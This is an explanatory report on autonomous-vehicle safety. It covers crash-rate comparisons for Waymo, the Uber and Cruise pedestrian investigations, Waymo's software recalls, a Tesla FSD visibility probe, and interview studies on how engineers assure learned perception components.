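The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. Companies have to report even contacts too slight for an ordinary driver to call the police, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a person would normally have reported. Only 22% qualified, according to Carrier Management (2026). These crashes included 64 involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this rate was 68% below that of human drivers.

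ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives crash-rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is well below Waymo's 90%, partly because the two analyses count different crashes over different periods. The IIHS analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports it uses.

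Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old. An insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection, because newer cars explain little of the difference it found. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

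Crash-rate findings for one company's cars don't transfer to another's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless fleets in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. Most companies don't publish the mileage needed for such a comparison.

#### Deaths and new software

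Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one fatal crash. Waymo's cars have already been involved in fatal crashes, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles.

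Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software versions. Subtracting its totals to March 2026 from those to June gives about 26 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The newer software may be better, but chance alone could explain the difference, and later corrections to earlier reports could also affect it. A single quarter is even less informative about serious injuries, because the fleet has had only three such crashes in its history. The record is therefore strong evidence about the service so far, but much weaker evidence about a model retrained last month.

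### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator who should have been supervising the car was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash in a 2019 report.

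| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar, classified her as "other" and treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
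| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and warned the operator |

The radar detected the pedestrian about 5.5 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 28 metres to stop, so it could have avoided her by braking 1.5 seconds before impact. A detection test that checked only whether the software found an object at that spot would have recorded a success.

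The failure was in how the software used its detections. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore never identified that the pedestrian was crossing the road, although her successive positions showed it. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Programmers had chosen both features, as well as the one-second wait, which Uber had added to stop the car from braking for false alarms.

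Engineers could have exposed the lost history with a component test, even without imagining this crash. They could have taken recordings of moving objects, changed the class labels at random and checked whether the predicted paths persisted. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road would have exposed it too, but only if someone had thought of that scenario. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the automatic braking that Uber had switched off. According to the NTSB report, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

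The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Better evidence about the classifier would have addressed only part of these problems.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

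Cruise's lawyers commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and published it in January 2024. Exponent found that the car had registered a collision but wrongly placed the impact on its side. The car was programmed to clear the traffic lane after a side impact, so it moved off. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

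The perception errors were dangerous because of the rule that determined what the car did next. A car with the same detector would have been safe if it had stayed stopped whenever it could not locate a pedestrian it had just hit. Cruise made much the same change when it recalled its 950 cars in November 2023.

In the recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had then driven about 5 million miles without human drivers. If the estimate is right, the fleet had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the situation within that distance, so a clean record up to 1 October would have been weak evidence that the car could handle it. Engineers could have tested the response by simulating a collision and then giving the software a wrong impact position or removing the pedestrian from its list of objects.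 Such a test needs the complete driving software, but engineers choose which errors to inject based on how the perception component can fail.

### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a recall of a driverless fleet usually means a software update. Waymo has issued several such recalls, each covering more cars than the last.

| Date | Cars | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck that was being towed |
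| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flooded lanes on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (two recalls) |

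#### A truck, a pole and some gates

The clearest case of a wrong prediction occurred in Phoenix in December 2023, when a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo explained that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup persistently faced a different direction from the one it was moving in. A test set of ordinary traffic would contain almost no such vehicles, but engineers could still have tested the predictor by rotating the recorded vehicles while keeping their motion the same.

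The pole crash had a different cause. In May 2024, an empty car pulling over in an alley hit a wooden pole at 8 mph. According to the recall report, the software had assigned the pole a low damage score, a rating of how harmful hitting an object would be, and the map lacked the hard edge of the roadway. An engineer could have found the wrong score by reviewing the values for common objects, and a drive through a simulated alley might also have revealed it. Testing whether the detector could find poles would not have exposed the error.

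Waymo knew of 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers when it issued the May 2025 recall, none of which injured anyone. A perception system could plausibly have trouble detecting a thin chain, but the recall report doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and misjudged the gap. These causes call for different repairs, and an outsider can't tell which one Waymo made.

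#### School buses and floodwater

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The school district in Austin counted about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. In some cases the cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The law made this scenario easy to foresee. Running it as a closed-loop test could have revealed the failure, while checking the detector on single pictures of buses might not have.

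The flooding recall shows the difference between perception and decision more clearly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit. Floodwater swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, NHTSA noted that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car but still let it drive into the water.

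A water detector could therefore have passed its own test while the car remained unsafe. To find the fault, engineers would have had to give the planner a correctly detected flood and check whether it stopped the car. Waymo's interim remedy tightened weather restrictions and updated the maps, which changed the ODD but not the model. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the cars had this update by the day of the second incident, before Waymo filed the recall.

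#### Closed freeway lanes

At least 13 Waymo cars had entered closed freeway work zones by June 2026, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on a repair.

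The closed-lane problem had returned by November, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Days earlier, California's motor-vehicle department had barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three times that robotaxis entered work zones near Burlingame and one time that a robotaxi tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

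The recall reports don't show whether the June and November cases share a cause. The sign detector may have missed closures that looked unusual, or the planner may have given a correctly detected sign too little weight against the map. Replaying the recorded sensor data through each component would distinguish these explanations, and Waymo presumably has the recordings.

### A good average and a repeatable defect

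Most of these defects would barely show up in Waymo's crash statistics. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so a defect in handling closed freeway lanes cannot affect it. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child is not counted as a crash, nor is an empty car stranded in a flood if nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys.

An average crash rate can also hide a defect that injures people. Suppose a situation arises once in 100 million miles and the software causes a serious injury every time. Waymo's rate of serious crashes would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.02 per million miles, still about 90% below the human benchmark of 0.21. At the pace of spring 2026, roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would encounter the situation about twice a year and seriously injure someone each time.

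Blind spots vary from one human driver to another, but the cars in a driverless fleet share the same software and therefore its defects. Waymo estimated in its flood recall report that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. In the two collisions with the same towed truck, the second car repeated the first car's mistake because it was running the same model on nearly the same scene.

This also weakens the statistics slightly, because the intervals in the table of crash rates assume that crashes are independent, whereas a single flood or badly towed truck can cause several in one day. With reductions as large as Waymo's, a few such clusters would not reverse the result. They matter more for serious injuries, where three extra crashes would double the total.

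The average crash rate still matters. If Waymo's benchmark is roughly right, human drivers would have been in about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance. A regulator who kept the cars off the road until nobody could find a rare defect would be accepting those crashes. But the average doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place, since repairing it would prevent further injuries without giving up the lower crash rate.

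### A child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The scene closely resembles the one in the pedestrian calculation. According to Waymo's statement, quoted by Motor1, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed. The investigation was still open when Motor1 reported the case.

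If Waymo's account is right, the detector worked and the remaining question is the car's speed. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. The braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would therefore have stopped it from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. Driving about 1 mph slower past the parked SUV might have avoided contact.

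That is easier to calculate afterwards than to decide beforehand, because a rule for such places also has to cover thousands of parked cars with nobody behind them. But the calculation requires the distance at which the detector responded. An investigator who knew only the speeds and the injury could not tell whether to ask for a detector that responds faster or a lower driving speed.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

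Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system that a human supervises, not an ADS. The NHTSA investigation is still relevant because it concerns a particular component, a run-time monitor called degradation detection. This monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras FSD relies on, and to warn the driver.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD's visibility monitor did not detect the impaired view, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. In other crashes, which NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never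 detected it. Tesla updated the monitor after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

In the latest known step, on 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". NHTSA thinks it may show what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras alone, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. The case is at the engineering analysis stage, the last before NHTSA closes it or seeks a recall, so NHTSA has not yet established a defect.

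A monitor like Yang and Wang's, which flags the disappearance of a tracked object, could not have helped in crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead. A monitor that assesses the image itself might work better. Engineers can test one by adding glare to recorded drives and measuring how many seconds of warning the driver gets. They would also have to count false alarms, because drivers learn to ignore a warning that appears too often in sunny weather.

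Crashes per mile are a particularly poor guide to the safety of the AI component. An attentive driver may take over when the cameras fail, so the crash rate reflects both the driver and the software. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Better component logs would help to fill these gaps in the vehicle-level record.

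### Causes that the records leave open

The two crash investigations describe what the software did moment by moment. Recall reports usually give much less detail. They have to identify the cars, the danger and the remedy, but a phrase like "area of improvement", which Waymo used for the floods, doesn't show whether engineers retrained a model, changed a rule or redrew a map. Recall counts therefore can't show what share of failures comes from learned components. They also can't be used to rank companies, because a fleet that drives more miles and reports more openly will usually have more recalls.

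When the documents give a cause, it is often in the software around the learned component. Uber's software discarded the history of an object whose class had changed. Cruise's car followed a rule for side impacts, and Waymo's car gave a pole the wrong score. Designers made these choices, and a larger training set would not have corrected them. But each choice turned an uncertain output from perception or prediction into a dangerous movement, or left the car without protection against one. This favours testing components together with the logic that uses their outputs, which covers more than a detection score but less than a whole-vehicle test.

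In hindsight, all the missing tests look more obvious than they were. After the collisions in Phoenix, anyone can write a test with a pickup towed backwards at an angle. Before them, a developer could have tested thousands of odd arrangements of vehicles and still have left that one out. A fairer standard is whether a general method would have exposed the weakness without knowledge of the accident. Changing class labels at random would probably have exposed Uber's lost history, and the law made the need for a school bus test clear. It is harder to be confident that any method in ordinary use in 2023 would have produced the right test for the woman under the Cruise car.

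## What engineers report about assuring learned components

Crash investigations and recall reports rarely show how engineers tested a component before it failed, or what they knew about its training data. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed engineers about these matters. The answers are good evidence of how companies work and which tasks engineers find hard. They can't show that a practice makes cars safer, because the studies don't compare companies' practices with their failure rates or crash records.

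### A survey from 2017

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with Swedish industry partners, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, and a survey of 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems. Twenty of the respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. In the survey, 29 people said their organisation regarded verifying and validating machine learning as particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared.

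The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the sample probably overrepresents people with an interest in the subject. Yet none considered themselves experts in machine learning, and eight reported no knowledge of it. Those who knew more tended to rate the opacity of trained models as a more important problem (rank correlation of 0.61), so a better-informed sample might have been more worried.

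Respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising method and probabilistic methods the least. BMW later based its framework largely on probabilistic methods, so the ranking is better evidence of what engineers were familiar with in 2017 than of what works.

Workshop participants also asked whether they could treat a wrong classification like a random hardware failure, with a permitted rate, and what complete test coverage would mean for a neural network. ISO 26262 left both questions open. Engineers can now set permitted error rates under the newer standards, but research on neuron coverage has not produced a convincing definition of complete coverage.

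The participants favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that detects unfamiliar input and switches to conventional software. SMIRK, the simulated braking system whose safety case Borg later co-wrote, has a similar monitor, which caused most of the cases where the system missed a pedestrian. Engineers' support for a method is a reason to test it, but it is weak evidence about the method's side effects.

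### From a safety goal to a label

Between December 2021 and April 2022, researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a company that labels data. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) analyses what the interviewees said about data, labels and business relations. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the same interviews to study requirements, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

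The interviewed engineers, who build these systems, disagreed about whether component requirements can be derived from the vehicle's. One described starting with a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system. Another thought it impossible to capture an automated vehicle's behaviour this way, and preferred to start with rough requirements and learn from road tests how the car should behave.

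Interviewees who divided the requirements had trouble when they reached the data. One of them could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software works. The requirement passes from system engineers to developers and then to the people who specify the data, and it may lose part of its meaning at each step.

One engineer described making the requirements for each component achievable by running several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they were very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This works only if their errors are nearly independent, which was not true of Gottschalk and colleagues' networks. The interviewees could not discuss specific target values because of confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how much benefit their companies claim from such redundancy.

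Engineers also report problems with labelling. Hundreds of labellers had interpreted one team's instructions differently, and the team found that the resulting inconsistent class labels were a bigger problem than bounding boxes a few pixels out of place. At a later workshop with 25 people from industry, consistency received the most votes among labelling problems. But the published percentages imply only 5 of 31 votes, against 4 for each of the next three topics, so the engineers' descriptions are more useful than the ranking.

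More recent interviews suggest that these problems have persisted. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Unclear definitions left labellers unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian.

Participants also described labelling problems that arise under pressure. One reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the labels to 5%, and another that repairing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. A third said that conflicting versions had destroyed 15% of a team's lidar labels. Each figure comes from one participant, so none is an estimate for the industry.

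### Parts developed for an unknown vehicle

A supplier may develop a pedestrian detector before any carmaker has ordered it. In ISO 26262, such a part is a safety element out of context. The supplier makes assumptions about the safety requirements the part will have to meet and how the rest of the vehicle will work. It develops and verifies the part against these assumptions, then gives them to the carmaker with the part. The carmaker must check that they hold in the actual vehicle. If one does not, the companies have to change the part or the vehicle and analyse how the change affects safety.

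For a learned component, the assumptions must also cover the training data and what the labels mean. The following examples show what could go wrong with a pedestrian detector.

| The supplier assumes | The actual vehicle |
|---|---|
| Detecting a person at 25 metres is soon enough at 50 km/h | A loaded van that brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6 needs 26 metres to stop |
| The camera is at the height of a car's windscreen | A truck's camera sees people from higher up |
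| Riders are not pedestrians | The planner slows down beside parked cars only for pedestrians |
| The tracker keeps an object for up to nine missed frames | The carmaker's tracker drops it after three |
| The vehicle will be used where the training images were recorded | The carmaker sells it in a country with different streets and weather |

If the detector finds a person at exactly 25 metres, it meets its requirement, but the van still hits the person at about 13 km/h. In the workshops of Borg and colleagues, camera height was a concern when car and truck makers discussed to what extent training data from a car could be used for a truck.

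#### What gets lost between the companies

Engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues reported that suppliers may receive requirements too abstract to build to. One engineer said customers demanded that the system "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which left the engineer to derive something feasible for each component. The definition of the operating conditions may also be incomplete at the start. A safety engineer described a loop in which the team finds a triggering condition, restricts the function and repeats the analysis until the remaining conditions are acceptable. The supplier's original assumptions can therefore become wrong while it is still developing the part.

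Carmakers may learn too little about how the supplier built the component. The same safety engineer said that a supplier's development details are intellectual property, so a carmaker normally sees them only in joint reviews on site. Another interviewee wanted to know how a labelling company worked before judging whether its labels were reliable. A third said a carmaker had to prove due diligence in case of a lawsuit, so it was "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says".

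Testing the complete vehicle cannot fill these gaps. A carmaker that tests a bought detector on its own recordings may not know whether the supplier trained it on the same streets, which could inflate the score. The carmaker may buy two detectors so that one can catch what the other misses, but both suppliers may have used the same public dataset or labelling company. If the car fails to brake for a construction worker, the test shows the failure but not whether the labelling instructions left out construction workers.

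Even someone who cares only about the vehicle's behaviour therefore has a practical reason to require evidence about the component. The supplier could provide the labelling instructions, the recording locations and the number of pedestrians in each group, and let an independent assessor inspect a sample of the images under a confidentiality agreement. It would not need to hand over every image.

Some carmakers are already changing how they choose suppliers. One interviewee's company chose suppliers it could work with closely rather than the cheapest or most accurate ones. Closer cooperation makes it easier to revise assumptions, but the carmaker still needs a record of which assumptions applied to which version of the model. One participant in the study by Saeeda and colleagues said a team could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem.

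The interviews are credible evidence that these gaps exist, but not that they are equally common everywhere. Only one component supplier and one labelling company took part in the 2023 study. Suppliers and carmakers also have an interest in blaming each other, so suppliers may exaggerate how unrealistic their customers are, and carmakers may exaggerate how secretive their suppliers are. Some engineers spoke in front of colleagues or a manager, and may have been less frank about their own company's mistakes as a result.

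The gap is even wider for general-purpose language models like those Feakins and colleagues tested, because the developer may have made no assumptions about a vehicle for the carmaker to check.

### New models and old requirements

Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They use "requirements debt" to mean missing, unclear or outdated requirements that cause more work later. For example, a team may extend a detector to also predict where pedestrians will walk. If nobody specifies how far ahead or how accurately it must predict, the testers can't determine whether it passes.

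One engineering manager said tests that once came only from Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, now vary from country to country. A supplier that sells one detector in several markets may therefore have to maintain several sets of requirements and recheck the detector against each set after retraining.

The interviews support the claim that requirements change often, but much of the explanation of how this leads to unsafe or uncertifiable systems comes from the researchers. The sample is also hard to describe precisely, because the paper reports 13 companies but its participant list names 11, including Wabtec, which mainly supplies railways.

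These interviews offer little direct evidence about end-to-end models. Saeeda and Abraham associate the move to these models with requirements that no longer fit, but the interviewee they quote spoke only of "evolving architectures" that decide according to the situation. That could equally describe a modular system.

There is similarly little evidence about ISO/PAS 8800 in daily use. The standard appeared in late 2024, while Saeeda and colleagues were still conducting their interviews, and they don't list it among their examples of standards that companies used for labelling. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* observes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from implementation to data and tools. Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees report many of their difficulties with data and tools, so the standard addresses a need, but the interviews don't show whether it helps.

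*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) presents a worked example instead of interviews. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge a battery has left, and to the AI system around that model. The complete vehicle function and its conventional parts stay under ISO 26262. The example leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors, which makes it much simpler than a pedestrian detector. Even this system requires repeated feedback between the AI system and the safety concept of the surrounding system. When different companies develop the two, they have to exchange that feedback across the same company boundary that interviewees found difficult.

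Most of these studies centre on Sweden, and their research teams overlap. Borg co-wrote both 2023 papers, and two of his co-authors on those papers also worked on the 2025 labelling study. Employees of the driving-software company Zenseact and the labelling company Kognic co-wrote the 2023 papers, and a Volvo Cars employee co-wrote the labelling study. These people know the work well, but a labelling company benefits if carmakers spend more on labels. The agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams in different countries would be. The findings about suppliers may apply less to a company such as Waymo, which develops its own driving models.

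### The effort of checking a safety case

Engineers who have assembled a safety case must still decide how much to trust it. In some methods, they rate their confidence in each piece of evidence and then calculate confidence in the main claim. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites a recent survey in which practitioners named the extra effort as a key barrier to using confidence methods.

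Diemert and Weber estimate that their method, Certus, would take 13 hours to apply to a safety case with about 350 elements, compared with 14 and 26 hours for two other methods. That size is close to the average of six published examples. They calculated these times rather than measuring them, assuming that an engineer needs five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about how the claims combine.

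The first assumption, five minutes per piece of evidence, accounts for 11 of the 13 hours because the example contains 132 pieces. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document, but probably not to judge whether the test images represent the road or whether labellers treated construction workers consistently. At an hour per piece, the assessment would take about 134 hours, and the engineers would have to repeat part of it whenever retraining changed the evidence.
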